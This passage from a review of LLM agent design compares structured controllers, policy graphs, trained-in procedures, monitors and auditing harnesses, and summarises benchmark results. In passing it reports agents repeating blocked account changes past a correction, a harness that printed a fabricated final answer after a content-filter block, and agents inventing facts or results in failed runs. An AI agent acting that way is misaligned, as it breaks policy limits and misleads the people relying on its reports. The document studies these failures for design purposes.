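Another weakness is that the simulated customers can respond differently to the same instruction. In the published Zoom example, both agents told the customer to check whether the browser had permission to use the microphone. In the whole-procedure conversation, the customer found that permission was missing, which solved the problem. In the LangGraph conversation, the customer answered that the browser already had permission. Dennis and colleagues fault the LangGraph agent for never identifying missing permission as the cause, but its customer had ruled that out. Such differences should mostly even out over 200 conversations, but this example doesn't support their explanation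 of why LangGraph did worse.

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that the particular setup mattered. It tested the travel procedure with a model of only 3 billion parameters, under a controller that also tracked the current node and inserted its instructions. This agent failed in 4.5% of conversations, against 24% for the much larger Claude Sonnet under LangGraph, but its average score for task success was lower, at 3.93 against 4.17. The small model must have scored exactly 4 in nearly every conversation, while Sonnet scored 5 more often.

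### How well agents follow written policies

Structure does better in tests where agents use tools and a program can check the outcome. One is τ²-bench, which the Soteria experiments drew on for customer service tasks. It gives the agent a written company policy and tools that change customers' accounts. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran each task four times with GPT-5.4, first in a plain ReAct loop and then with the PolicyGuide system.

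| Domain | Loop, average success | Loop, success in all four runs | PolicyGuide, average success | PolicyGuide, success in all four runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% | 77.5% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 80.0% | 59.6% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 19.3% | 86.6% | 61.4% |

GPT-5.4 was unreliable even with the policy in its prompt. It succeeded in all four runs on fewer than a fifth of the telecom tasks.

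PolicyGuide converts the policy into a graph in advance. Before each reply to the customer, a second model processes the conversation, identifies the first step the agent hasn't completed and generates an instruction for the agent's next action. Code stores the position in the graph between turns. The gain was largest in telecom, where Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the policy's requirements concern steps in a set order, compared with under 5% in the other two domains.

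They also tested the parts separately. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs. The retail and telecom tests used smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain loop | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no second model | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Second model with the policy text, no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
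| Second model with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt, which is close to the method that performed best in the LangGraph comparison, helped a little in two domains here but hurt performance considerably in the third. The agent did much better when something outside it kept track of the steps.

PolicyGuide mostly guides the agent instead of enforcing the policy. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the program removes the tool call and sends a correction, but only once per customer message. If the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, it can go through.

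*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a stricter check on individual actions, in which a second model reviews every call that would change data and can block it. In tests by Kang and colleagues, this system raised the share of airline tasks that succeeded in all four runs from 75% to 100% when the agent should refuse the customer. When the customer was entitled to a change, the share stayed at 19.2% with PolicyGuard but rose to 34.6% with PolicyGuide's step-by-step guidance.

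Older models also followed policies better with structure. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that structured prompting let GPT-4o-mini follow business rules better than the more capable GPT-4o across 703 simulated support conversations.

Some violations happen because the agent lacks a fact, and no procedure in its prompt can fix that. Suppose a shop forbids refunds on accounts under investigation for fraud, but records the investigations in a system the agent can't read. The agent can follow every step in its prompt and still break the rule. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a benchmark of such cases and tested five frontier models. They reviewed all 600 runs individually and changed 32 of the original labels, so even counting these violations takes care. An external check can catch them only if it has access to the missing facts.

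### Who chooses the next step

The clearest evidence for structure comes from *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BMO. The team used a model to help turn each policy into a graph, then reviewed the graph and froze it before testing. Each node has its own part of the policy, selected tools and a required format for its result. Code checks the result, saves useful facts for later nodes and moves to a permitted next node. The baseline was a single agent with the whole policy in its prompt.

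The tests covered five workflows, three from public benchmarks and two from the bank, and used relatively cheap models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. STAGE did better in all 18 pairings of workflow and model. The share of cases that succeeded in all three runs rose by 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues then kept the graph fixed and changed one part at a time, which separates the two factors that the LangGraph comparison mixed. The table again shows the share of cases that succeeded in all three runs.

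| Workflow and model | STAGE | Whole policy at every node | Model picks the next node |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Bank disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Bank disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Both changes made the agent less reliable. These models did worse when they could see the whole policy (middle column), which conflicts with Dennis and colleagues' explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest that the full policy may be too much for cheaper models, though they didn't test this. STAGE also passes facts between nodes in a structured form, so a node with a short prompt still receives what earlier nodes found. In the last column's version, the model could jump to any node in the graph, so the drop in reliability there shows the value of restricting transitions.

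The difference was greatest on long procedures. In the longest bank disputes, STAGE met every requirement in 70.2% to 91.2% of runs across the three models, while the baseline never did.

These results may not carry over to the strongest models, which Luo and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't measure how much work it takes to write a graph or update it when a policy changes. A mistake in the graph would affect every case, just as a missing precondition does in a planner.

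### StructureClaw and the value of specialized knowledge

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement in any of these studies, but the result provides little evidence about control. Its agent models buildings and other structures, calculates how they respond to loads, and reports the results. A run succeeds only if it passes every required check, including a match with a reference model of the structure. On 50 standard tasks with nine language models and three runs each, the share of successful runs rose from 22.0% with a generic setup to 82.9% with the full system.

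The two setups differ in several ways, and Qin and colleagues state that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single component. The full system can select specialized instructions for the type of structure, such as a steel frame, and has its own expectations about intermediate files and its own guidance on checking them. The generic version produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but the model matched the reference in only 25.0% of runs. It usually reached the modeling step and then got the engineering wrong, which suggests missing knowledge more than steps in the wrong order.

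Another test comes closer to isolating the controller by replacing StructureClaw's control program with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent loop, while keeping the same engineering tools. With the model GLM-5.2 and the specialized setup, OpenClaw succeeded in 96.7% of runs and StructureClaw in 97.3%, a difference of one run in 150. With the generic setup, both succeeded in 36.7%. Changing the controller made almost no difference to success on these tasks, while the specialized setup added about 60 percentage points with either controller. StructureClaw's program was faster, taking 196 seconds per task compared with 382 for OpenClaw, and made slightly fewer tool calls.

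StructureClaw itself runs a ReAct-style loop, so the 60.9-point gain is not evidence that a fixed sequence of steps beats a loop.

### When structure saves money

Structure reduces computation when code replaces model calls, and increases it when it adds calls or makes several agents read the same material. *AgentOrch* (2026) compares agents that choose each step as they go with workflows that a model writes in full before seeing the specific case. On the same written procedures, the step-by-step agents made 23.2 times as many model calls and generated 3.64 times as many tokens. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports an "agentic tax", the extra computation a ReAct loop needs compared with a fixed workflow using the same tools.

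STAGE usually cost more than its baseline. Its nodes produced structured results for checking and sometimes needed several attempts. STAGE was cheaper in only a few pairings of model and task, such as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on bank disputes.

Splitting work between agents can be expensive too. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares a single loop with a multi-agent workflow for translating scientific code. Both used Claude Opus 5 and completed the same files, but the single loop cost about 40% as much as the multi-agent workflow. Each file was small compared with the background material an agent had to read first, so splitting the files between agents meant paying for that reading many times.

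### How much of a task to prescribe

Most of these studies compare a fully structured agent with an unstructured one, but a designer can also prescribe only part of a task. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how much to prescribe. It divides a harness into a workflow, which sets the subgoals, and guidance, which influences how the agent pursues each one.

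The theory treats success as a chain of stages. A task is recoverable if some way of continuing can still reach the right answer. If *p*ₜ is the probability that stage *t* leaves the task recoverable, given that the earlier stages did, the probability of success over *T* stages is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T

Each new stage multiplies the overall success rate by a factor that is usually below 1, so it is worth including only if it makes the rest of the task easier.

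The size of the subgoals matters because an agent makes progress in steps of a certain size. Under certain assumptions, Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on success:

*P* ≤ exp(−Σ[ηₜ + max(0, ρₜ − ln *M*ₜ)])

Here ηₜ is the unavoidable overhead of having a stage, ρₜ measures how far the subgoal is from the nearest amount of progress the agent can reliably make within the allowed steps, and *M*ₜ is the number of steps allowed. Allowing more steps can bring a large subgoal within reach, which lowers ρₜ. If ρₜ stays the same, extra steps help only slowly, because doubling *M*ₜ reduces the penalty for a badly sized subgoal by at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

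They illustrate this with a simulated agent that has to reach 100 by adding random numbers. It gets four moves per stage and must finish each stage within 2 of that stage's subgoal. One version adds between 6 and 14 per move. With a single stage it cannot succeed, because four moves total at most 56. With 20 stages, each subgoal is 5, and any move above 7 overshoots. The best number of stages lies in between and depends on the size of the agent's moves.

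In the theory, the effect of guidance depends on the retention gap Γ, the logarithm of the ratio of how strongly an instruction favors courses of action that keep the task recoverable to how strongly it favors the others. Guidance adds Γ to the stage's log-odds of success. Suppose a stage succeeds 60% of the time without guidance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An instruction that favors courses that keep the task recoverable by two to one doubles the odds to 3 to 1, raising success to 75%. If it favors the others by two to one, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1 and success falls to about 43%.

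Wang and colleagues add that stronger guidance amplifies whichever effect is already there. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone, since an instruction that helps when mild and harms when strong would also be consistent with the formula.

### When to stop adding stages

The third part of the theory covers harnesses that prescribe the first *m* stages and leave the rest to the agent. Suppose each prescribed stage succeeds 95% of the time, and the free remainder gets easier as the designer prescribes more:

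| Prescribed stages | All prescribed stages succeed | Free remainder succeeds | Total success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 75% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 82% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 85% | 72.9% |

Total success peaks at about 74% with two stages. A third stage makes the rest of the task slightly more reliable, but not by enough to offset its own 5% chance of failure.

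Wang and colleagues express this rule in logarithms, which turn the products into sums. Each stage adds a risk of *c* = −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. The first stage reduces the risk in the remainder by ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.223, the second by 0.089 and the third by 0.036. A stage is worth adding only if it removes more risk than it adds, so the third should be left out.

By the same rule, more capable models probably need fewer prescribed stages. If a better model completed the whole task 80% of the time on its own and 83% of the time after completing one prescribed stage, adding that stage would lower its overall success rate from 80% to about 79%.

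Stopping at the first stage that isn't worth adding works only if each further stage adds less benefit than the one before. The rule also assumes that all prescribed stages are equally reliable, that adding a later stage doesn't change how the agent handles earlier ones, and that success on the rest of the task depends only on how much is left. Prompt instructions can easily break the second assumption because the model reads them all from the start. In such cases, the designer has to test different numbers of stages directly.

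The rule maximizes completed tasks and gives every failure the same weight. But a shop would keep its approval check even if the check lowered the completion rate, because an unapproved payment is worse than an unfinished request.

### Tests of partial structure

Wang and colleagues tested how subgoal size affects success on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks. One model wrote workflows of 1 to 10 steps for each task, and another, GLM-5, tried to complete the task with each workflow. The pass rate was highest with six steps.

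The exact peak is uncertain because the results cover only 32 tasks, with one attempt at each task per workflow length. A single task therefore changes the pass rate by about 3 percentage points, and at a pass rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 9 points. The workflows were only text in the prompt, so the experiment did not test enforced stages. It also had no condition without a workflow. The results fit the idea that both very coarse and very fine plans can hurt performance, but they don't justify recommending six steps in general.

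A second experiment tested guidance by adding 0 to 10 rules to the prompt of a model that had to analyze charts from partial data, without seeing the images. With rules describing general qualities of a good analysis, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90% as more were added. With rules requiring the model to respect the limits of the data, the rate stayed near 35%. A random mixture of the two kinds of rules produced rates in between.

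The harm from unsuitable rules is large enough to take seriously, although each data point comes from only about 18 analyses. The benefit of suitable rules is less clear. Under the theory, adding more of them should reduce unsupported claims, but the rate stayed flat.

The evidence that partial structure helps on real tasks comes from a single case study, in which an agent scheduled batches of requests to a language model. Given a detailed ten-step workflow, the agent kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. It completed the task when it was given only the first three steps, which covered reading the inputs and choosing feasible sizes, and planned the rest itself. Wang and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern over many runs, but the simulated agents largely follow the theory's assumptions.

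In *OpenGame*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test an agent on a more open task, building browser games from written descriptions. The agent fills in marked places in a code template instead of writing each script from scratch. Without this restriction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for working builds fell from 72.4 to 62.3, and its score for matching the request fell from 65.1 to 53.5. The template constrains how the program is organized more than the order of the agent's steps, so structure can help with an open task without prescribing a full sequence.

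### Training the procedure into the model

Training can also build a procedure into a model's weights. In the follow-up to the LangGraph comparison, Dennis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of example conversations along different paths through each flowchart, then trained small Qwen models on them. At run time, the model gets a one-line description of its role, and neither the prompt nor the surrounding program contains the procedure.

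The table compares the failure rates with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the two earlier methods.

| Procedure | Trained small model | LangGraph | Whole procedure in prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel (3 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom (8 billion parameters) | 11% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance (8 billion parameters) | 9% | 17% | 5% |

The 8-billion-parameter models reached 87% to 98% of the scores that Sonnet achieved with the whole procedure in its prompt. In the travel tests, the 3-billion-parameter model failed less often than Sonnet but had lower average task success, the same pattern as when an external controller ran it. The tests were again conversations with simulated customers, without tools.

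Dennis and colleagues estimate that a trained model costs 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Sonnet given the whole procedure. For travel, the figures are about $0.001 and $0.133, although their earlier paper gave $0.103 for Sonnet. The estimate assumes a GPU kept busy with many simultaneous requests. Renting one continuously at their price of $2.50 an hour costs $60 a day, so a business with fewer than about 450 travel conversations a day wouldn't save money by switching from Sonnet.

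Replacing an external controller with training removes the enforcement that the controller can provide. The trained model has no routing failures "by construction", as Dennis and colleagues write, only in the sense that it has no separate routing step to fail. It can still skip a step or take the wrong branch, and there is no list of transitions that could block the error or that a reviewer could inspect. A shop that used such a model for refunds would still need an approval check in its payment service.

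Changing a rule also takes longer when it exists only in the model's weights. A shop that keeps its approval limit in code can lower it from $100 to $80 immediately by changing one number. With the limit in the weights, the shop has to generate new conversations, retrain the model and test it again. Dennis and colleagues put this at 30 to 50 minutes with eight high-end processors, or three to four hours with one. Their quick test afterwards uses 50 conversations, so it would have about a 60% chance of missing a mistake that affects 1% of conversations.

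## Where authored structure fails on open tasks

A refund procedure exists before anyone builds the agent, so a designer can copy it into states, branches or action rules. On an open task, the designer has to guess what the agent will need, and the guess can go wrong in five ways. The agent may meet a situation that no state represents, or need an action it doesn't have. The steps may divide the work in the wrong places. Exceptions may multiply until nobody can foresee how they interact. There may also be no test that captures the goal.

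### A situation that no state represents

An April 2026 study, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tests this problem most directly. The researchers argue that an agent with a fixed set of states can't represent a phenomenon its designer didn't expect, much as F.E.A.R.'s planner could use only the facts its world state had slots for. So they tried adding states during the task.

The test comes from developmental psychology. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The agent adds and removes objects to find out which of five are blickets, and whether the machine needs all the blickets or just one. In the main condition, the rule changes without warning. At first the machine might need A and B together. After it has lit up a set number of times, it needs C, D and E instead.

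All three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had only a description of the task. Another also had a state machine with four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The model chose the transitions, and code rejected any that weren't on the list. The third agent had the same state machine and four monitors, each looking for one kind of surprise. The monitor for a changed rule works as follows:

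1. Code checks that at least 10 steps have passed and that the monitor hasn't fired before.
2. A smaller model reads the last five messages and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly they suggest that a reliable rule has stopped working.
3. If the score is 6 or more, the program adds a state for investigating the change, with transitions to and from existing states.
4. The program tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed and that the new state is available.

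Each agent had 50 runs.

| Agent | Answered before the change (all correct) | Never lit the machine after the change (all wrong) | Correct when it did light the machine again | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 13 | 7 | 22 of 30 | 70% |
| Four fixed states | 3 | 14 | 31 of 33 | 68% |
| Fixed states and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 of 43 | 90% |

The agent worked out an unexpected rule despite its fixed states, and did so better than the model alone because it tested combinations more systematically. But it sometimes stopped too soon. In 14 runs it triggered the change and then gave the old answer, and the monitors reduced this to 3 runs.

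It isn't clear how they did so. According to the researchers, those 14 runs ended before the agent saw any evidence of the new rule. If so, a monitor that looks for a broken rule would have had nothing to detect. The researchers sorted the runs by how often the machine lit up, so some may have included a failed trial that the agent ignored. No version of the agent received the warning without the new state, and the warning alone may have been enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence that watching for surprises helps than that fixed states can't represent them.

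People wrote all four monitors and the states they add, so the agent would still have had no state for a fifth kind of surprise. Recognizing a surprise was sometimes not enough to handle it. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, the monitor for that surprise fired in 77% of runs, yet all three agents scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of placing objects mattered, the agent with monitors succeeded in 30% of runs and the model alone in 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. The monitors and states together added 30–50% to the cost of a run.

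### An action the agent doesn't have

Researchers have long used Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools, to test open-ended behavior. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023) describes an agent with three layers. A language model splits a goal into subgoals, a model plans each subgoal using nine actions such as "explore", "mine" and "craft", and hand-written scripts turn the actions into keyboard and mouse operations.

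The agent obtained all 262 items in the test at least once. It found a diamond within ten minutes of play in 67.5% of games, compared with 20% for the best earlier system. But Zhu and colleagues excluded from the test items that players can get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests or using a tool with a particular enchantment. None of the nine actions lets the agent trade, so no plan could include a trade until somebody wrote another script.

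Collecting items is also less open than it looks, because the game's recipes specify what each item requires. With subgoals and feedback but no access to recipes or the game's wiki, the agent found a diamond in 5% of games. Adding that information raised the figure to 35%, and a memory of earlier successful plans raised it to 67.5%.

In *Voyager* (2023), the model writes code to control the character and stores successful programs in a library for later programs to use. The agent can therefore add actions its designers never wrote, as long as the underlying programming interface supports them. But this means nobody can list in advance what the agent will be able to do.

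More recent models still struggle when they have to work out the steps themselves. For *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed tasks that depend on Minecraft's peculiar rules and built 813 test scenes from the rest. Single-hop tasks have one subgoal, while multi-hop tasks have two to four, some of which the instruction leaves out, such as preparing a tool before mining a block. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of single-hop tasks but 23.9% of multi-hop tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 40.4% and 7.6%, respectively. Claude reached about 55% of the milestones in the multi-hop tasks, so it often made progress without finishing.

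Those models date from early 2026, and current ones probably do better. In MineExplorer, the agent also has to infer each item's prerequisites from the scene, while the agent in *Ghost in the Minecraft* could look them up, so the scores don't mean that agents have become worse since then.

Agents that work with text can lack actions too. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Letta, an agent with a specialized memory system, with JAZ, the paper's own framework, which is little more than an agent loop. One test, StuLife, simulates a university semester as a sequence of 1,284 tasks. An exam question near the end covered fictional protocols, one of which a lecture had explained 497 tasks earlier.

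Letta's search tool ranked old messages by keywords and similarity of meaning. It returned the exam question itself and messages about protocols with similar names. Letta's agent needed an exact text match, which the tool didn't offer. JAZ's agent could write code, so it searched the whole history for the names. JAZ's agent answered correctly in all three runs, and Letta's in one.

### Steps that don't fit the problem

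The same researchers also tested ACE, a system that improves an agent's prompt as it works through a series of tasks. ACE always follows the same steps. After each task, one model call reflects on what happened and another adds lessons to a "playbook" in the prompt. This design is based on the assumptions that every task deserves its own review and that better instructions are the right remedy.

Neither assumption suited AppWorld, a set of 417 tasks involving everyday apps. JAZ's top-level model ran tasks in batches, read only the parts of the logs it needed, and wrote new tools as well as new instructions. ACE's reviews cost ten times as much per task, so Li and colleagues limited them to the first 42 tasks. JAZ completed 74.2% of tasks for $20.90 per run, and ACE completed 69.9% for $30.60. The difference in success rate is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the evidence that JAZ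 costs less is stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks.

An unsuitable division can also stop an agent from finishing. The scheduling agent failed with a ten-step workflow but succeeded with only the first three steps of that workflow.

### Exceptions that nobody considered together

Designers usually respond to gaps like these by adding exceptions. Each one can be easy to understand on its own, as Halo 2's impulses were, but they can combine badly. Suppose one of the refund shop's rules holds a payment while staff investigate suspected fraud, and another has the agent apologize for any refund that takes more than a day and explain the delay. Together, they make the agent warn a suspected fraudster about the investigation. Twelve such exceptions form 66 pairs and 4,096 possible combinations.

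*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from public logs of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs of the multi-agent system Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Blocking some requests and ensuring that a run ends with an answer are both reasonable, but together they made a crash look like a wrong answer. The people who had labeled these logs blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 runs.

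The monitors in the blicket experiment also needed a rule for conflicts. If several scored above the threshold, only the highest could fire, along with one runner-up if it was within a point. Even with this rule, giving the agent 125 steps in the version where order mattered led the monitors to make it settle on an answer too early, and it did worse than the model alone.

### A goal that no test captures

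MineExplorer uses code to check whether an item is in the agent's inventory, whether the agent has reached a place, or how many objects are in an area. Such checks work for "collect three planks" but not for "build an inviting house". Designers may therefore steer an agent toward what they can measure. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), Voyager's prompt for choosing new tasks focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond. Voyager uses a second model to judge whether each task succeeded, so it can attempt goals that code can't check. However, that model's mistakes can let bad programs into its library.

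Tests are hard to write even for goals that code can check. MineExplorer used five model-driven agents to design each scene and its checks together, and human reviewers accepted 78% of the results, but 66% for tasks with four subgoals.

Diagnosis is harder still, because an agent investigating an outage may spend hours on inferences that it can't confirm until the end. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, measure progress on such tasks by how much the agent's confidence changes:

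*d* = ½ Σ |*c*ₜ(*x*) − *c*ₜ₋₁(*x*)|

Here *c*ₜ(*x*) is the agent's confidence in inference *x* at step *t*. Suppose its confidence that the database caused the outage rises from 40% to 70%, while its confidence that the network caused it falls from 60% to 30%. Then *d* = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, which counts as progress if it exceeds a set threshold. *d* is the same whether or not the database caused the outage. If progress stalls while the same questions stay open, the program makes the agent look for new evidence.

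Luo and colleagues report that the full system beat every alternative on four benchmarks, two of them for diagnosis, with three different models. The confidence measure is therefore useful for noticing that an agent is stuck, but a shop or a hospital can't use it to detect when a confident diagnosis is wrong.

### The case for minimal structure

Some researchers conclude that designers should stop writing the structure. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This is satisfying and helps at first, he wrote, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use growing computing power overtake it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wanted researchers to build systems that can discover things, not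 build in what people have already discovered.

Applied to agents, the argument is that states and workflows are human knowledge that better models will no longer need. Some of the earlier results fit this. BT-Agent's lead over ReAct disappeared with its largest model, and SHERPA's state machines lowered scores in two tests with GPT-4o.

JAZ takes the idea close to its limit. Its one basic operation, *invoke*, starts an agent loop in which the model writes and runs Python code. Unlike in a simpler coding loop, this code can call *invoke* again to start another agent, and everything in the model's context, including its instructions and history, is also a variable that the code can search or pass on. When an agent's context window fills up, it can give the complete history to a new agent without copying or summarizing it. One JAZ run had done this 69 times by the time it reached the exam question.

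The table gives the results on StuLife with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. "Distant recall" covers the 207 tasks that need information from more than 50 tasks earlier.

| System | All graded tasks | Distant recall | Cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding loop with subagents | 60.0% | 32.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta | 70.9% | 61.8% | $42.10 |
| JAZ | 72.6% | 69.9% | $18.30 |

JAZ was barely better than Letta overall, but it was clearly better at distant recall and cost less than half as much. Li and colleagues suggest training models inside a minimal loop like this one so that the models learn to build their own workflows and tools, but they haven't tested this yet.

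JAZ's code is more minimal than its guidance. The agent received a message with instructions on when to hand over its work and a code template for doing so, and the AppWorld prompt described the overall process of improvement. Both the message and the prompt are authored structure, imposed as prompted constraints. JAZ also has optional hooks that let a developer cap spending, limit the number of steps or validate the result.

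Sutton's argument is about how well a system performs a task, so it is much weaker against enforced limits. The shop's approval rule specifies who may authorize a payment. It doesn't contain knowledge about how to process refunds, and a more capable model doesn't change who has that authority.

### Recorded and audited state

An August 2026 system adds structure of a kind that doesn't depend on knowing the task's steps. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, blame many failures on agents that do the work, keep track of it and judge whether it is finished, all in one growing context. They divide these jobs between three roles, which take turns:

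1. The manager reads a record of requirements, files and facts, then defines one subtask and how to tell whether it is complete. It can't touch the computer itself.
2. The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context. It is an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code, with its own loop.
3. The auditor inspects the result with read-only tools. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning.

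The manager marks an item complete only if the auditor found evidence for it. In one task, the agent had to fix a document's heading styles using a word processor. Claude Code on its own edited the file directly and stopped when the headings looked right. It scored 0 because the task required a different method. With the harness, the executor used the word processor, the auditor checked all 15 headings in the file, and the result scored 0.89.

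With Qwen 3.7-Plus, the harness raised task completion from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which mixes graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both comparisons used Claude Code with and without the harness. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, completion rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from 3 tasks to 9. With Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 7 to 12 of 34 OSWorld tasks. The OSWorld comparisons isolate the harness's effect less well, because the harness could use the command line as well as the screen, while the baselines acted one step at a time.

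The harness's effect on token use depended on the task and the model. It used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, it roughly tripled Qwen's token use, from 10.7 to 34.3 million per task, but cut Opus's from 16.5 to 11.1 million. Ma and colleagues think stronger models need fewer rounds of correction.

These results count against the view that structure only compensates for weak models, since Opus also improved. They conflict less with JAZ than they first appear to, because both systems preserve information outside the model's current context and let a model choose the subtasks. JAZ keeps the complete history and relies on the agent to search it, while LongHorizon-Harness keeps a short record and has another agent check each entry. Luo and colleagues point out that LongHorizon-Harness is less suitable when progress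 consists of uncertain inferences, because the checking agent needs something to inspect.

### Where errors enter long tasks

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) provide some evidence about what such checks could catch. They traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the earliest error that led to each failure. Half of these errors occurred within about the first fifth of the run. The most common kind was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

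In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that still relied on the same false belief. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

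The study also judged which controls could have reached each error. Several controls can apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
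| Human review | 33% |

None of these controls requires a designer to know the steps of the task, and the first and third resemble LongHorizon-Harness's auditor. But the percentages are estimates from logs annotated by a language model. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake, and the model placed the first error within one step of it 59% of the time. The team reports no such comparison for the judgements about controls, and didn't rerun any agent with a control in place. Because the team studied only failures, they can't say how often an independent judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

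### Handing the task to a person

The simplest repair is for the agent to stop and ask a person. LongHorizon-Harness's manager can do this when it needs information or permission from the user, and a refund agent could pass any request outside its listed cases to staff. The actions the agent can take on its own don't change, so every proof about those actions still holds. But the shop can no longer predict finishing times or staff workload, because it doesn't know how many cases the agent will pass on.

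This repair works only if the agent detects a problem. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem in less than a third of cases. The fallback also has to report the failure, unlike the program that printed an answer after a crash.

### An unrestricted agent as one node

A designer can keep a fixed outer structure and let an agent work freely inside one part of it. The refund machine could have an Investigate state, in which an agent searches for the order using any clues the customer gave. Code would then check that the order belongs to that customer. This would handle the wrong order number that makes a fixed sequence fail.

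LongHorizon-Harness treats a whole coding agent this way. The executor can plan and revise freely, but for at most 30 minutes per round. The manager and auditor get five minutes each, and there are at most 25 rounds, so a run can't exceed 16 hours and 40 minutes. The three roles also run in a predictable order.

The transitions around the Investigate node don't control the actions inside it, so any guarantee about those actions has to come from limits on the node's tools and a check on its result. If the node had access to the refund tool, the transitions would no longer ensure that the eligibility check came before a refund.

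### Structure revised during the task

Adding states at run time lets the structure respond to what the agent finds, but the designer no longer has one fixed diagram to verify. In the blicket experiment, each of the four monitors could fire once, so there were at most 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of added states, few enough for a designer to check. With 20 monitors, there would be more than a million. If the model wrote its own states instead, nobody could check them until it had written them.

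*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise by training a small model to build a workflow one edit at a time, for example by adding a verification step or rewriting a prompt. After each edit, a program checks the workflow and returns any errors with suggested repairs. Another model then runs the finished workflow. The paper reports better results than fixed workflows and other automated methods on twelve datasets covering mathematics, question answering and programming.

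Because editing ends before the final run, a shop could first verify the finished workflow against the shop's rules, as Soteria does with plans. But the workflow can't change if something unexpected happens during that run. A system that keeps editing would have to repeat the verification after every change.

### Free ordering with checks on irreversible actions

The last repair drops almost all of the authored sequence. The refund agent would run in a plain loop and could search for orders or ask questions at any point. The payment service would reject any refund that lacked a recorded eligibility check or a required approval, so the earlier proof that approval comes before payment would still hold.

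The shop could no longer predict much else about the agent. It could again follow any of millions of sequences, its cost would vary, and it might never notify the customer. A spending cap and a check before the case closes would restore some predictability. The trade seems worthwhile for a task with many possible routes and only a few dangerous actions.

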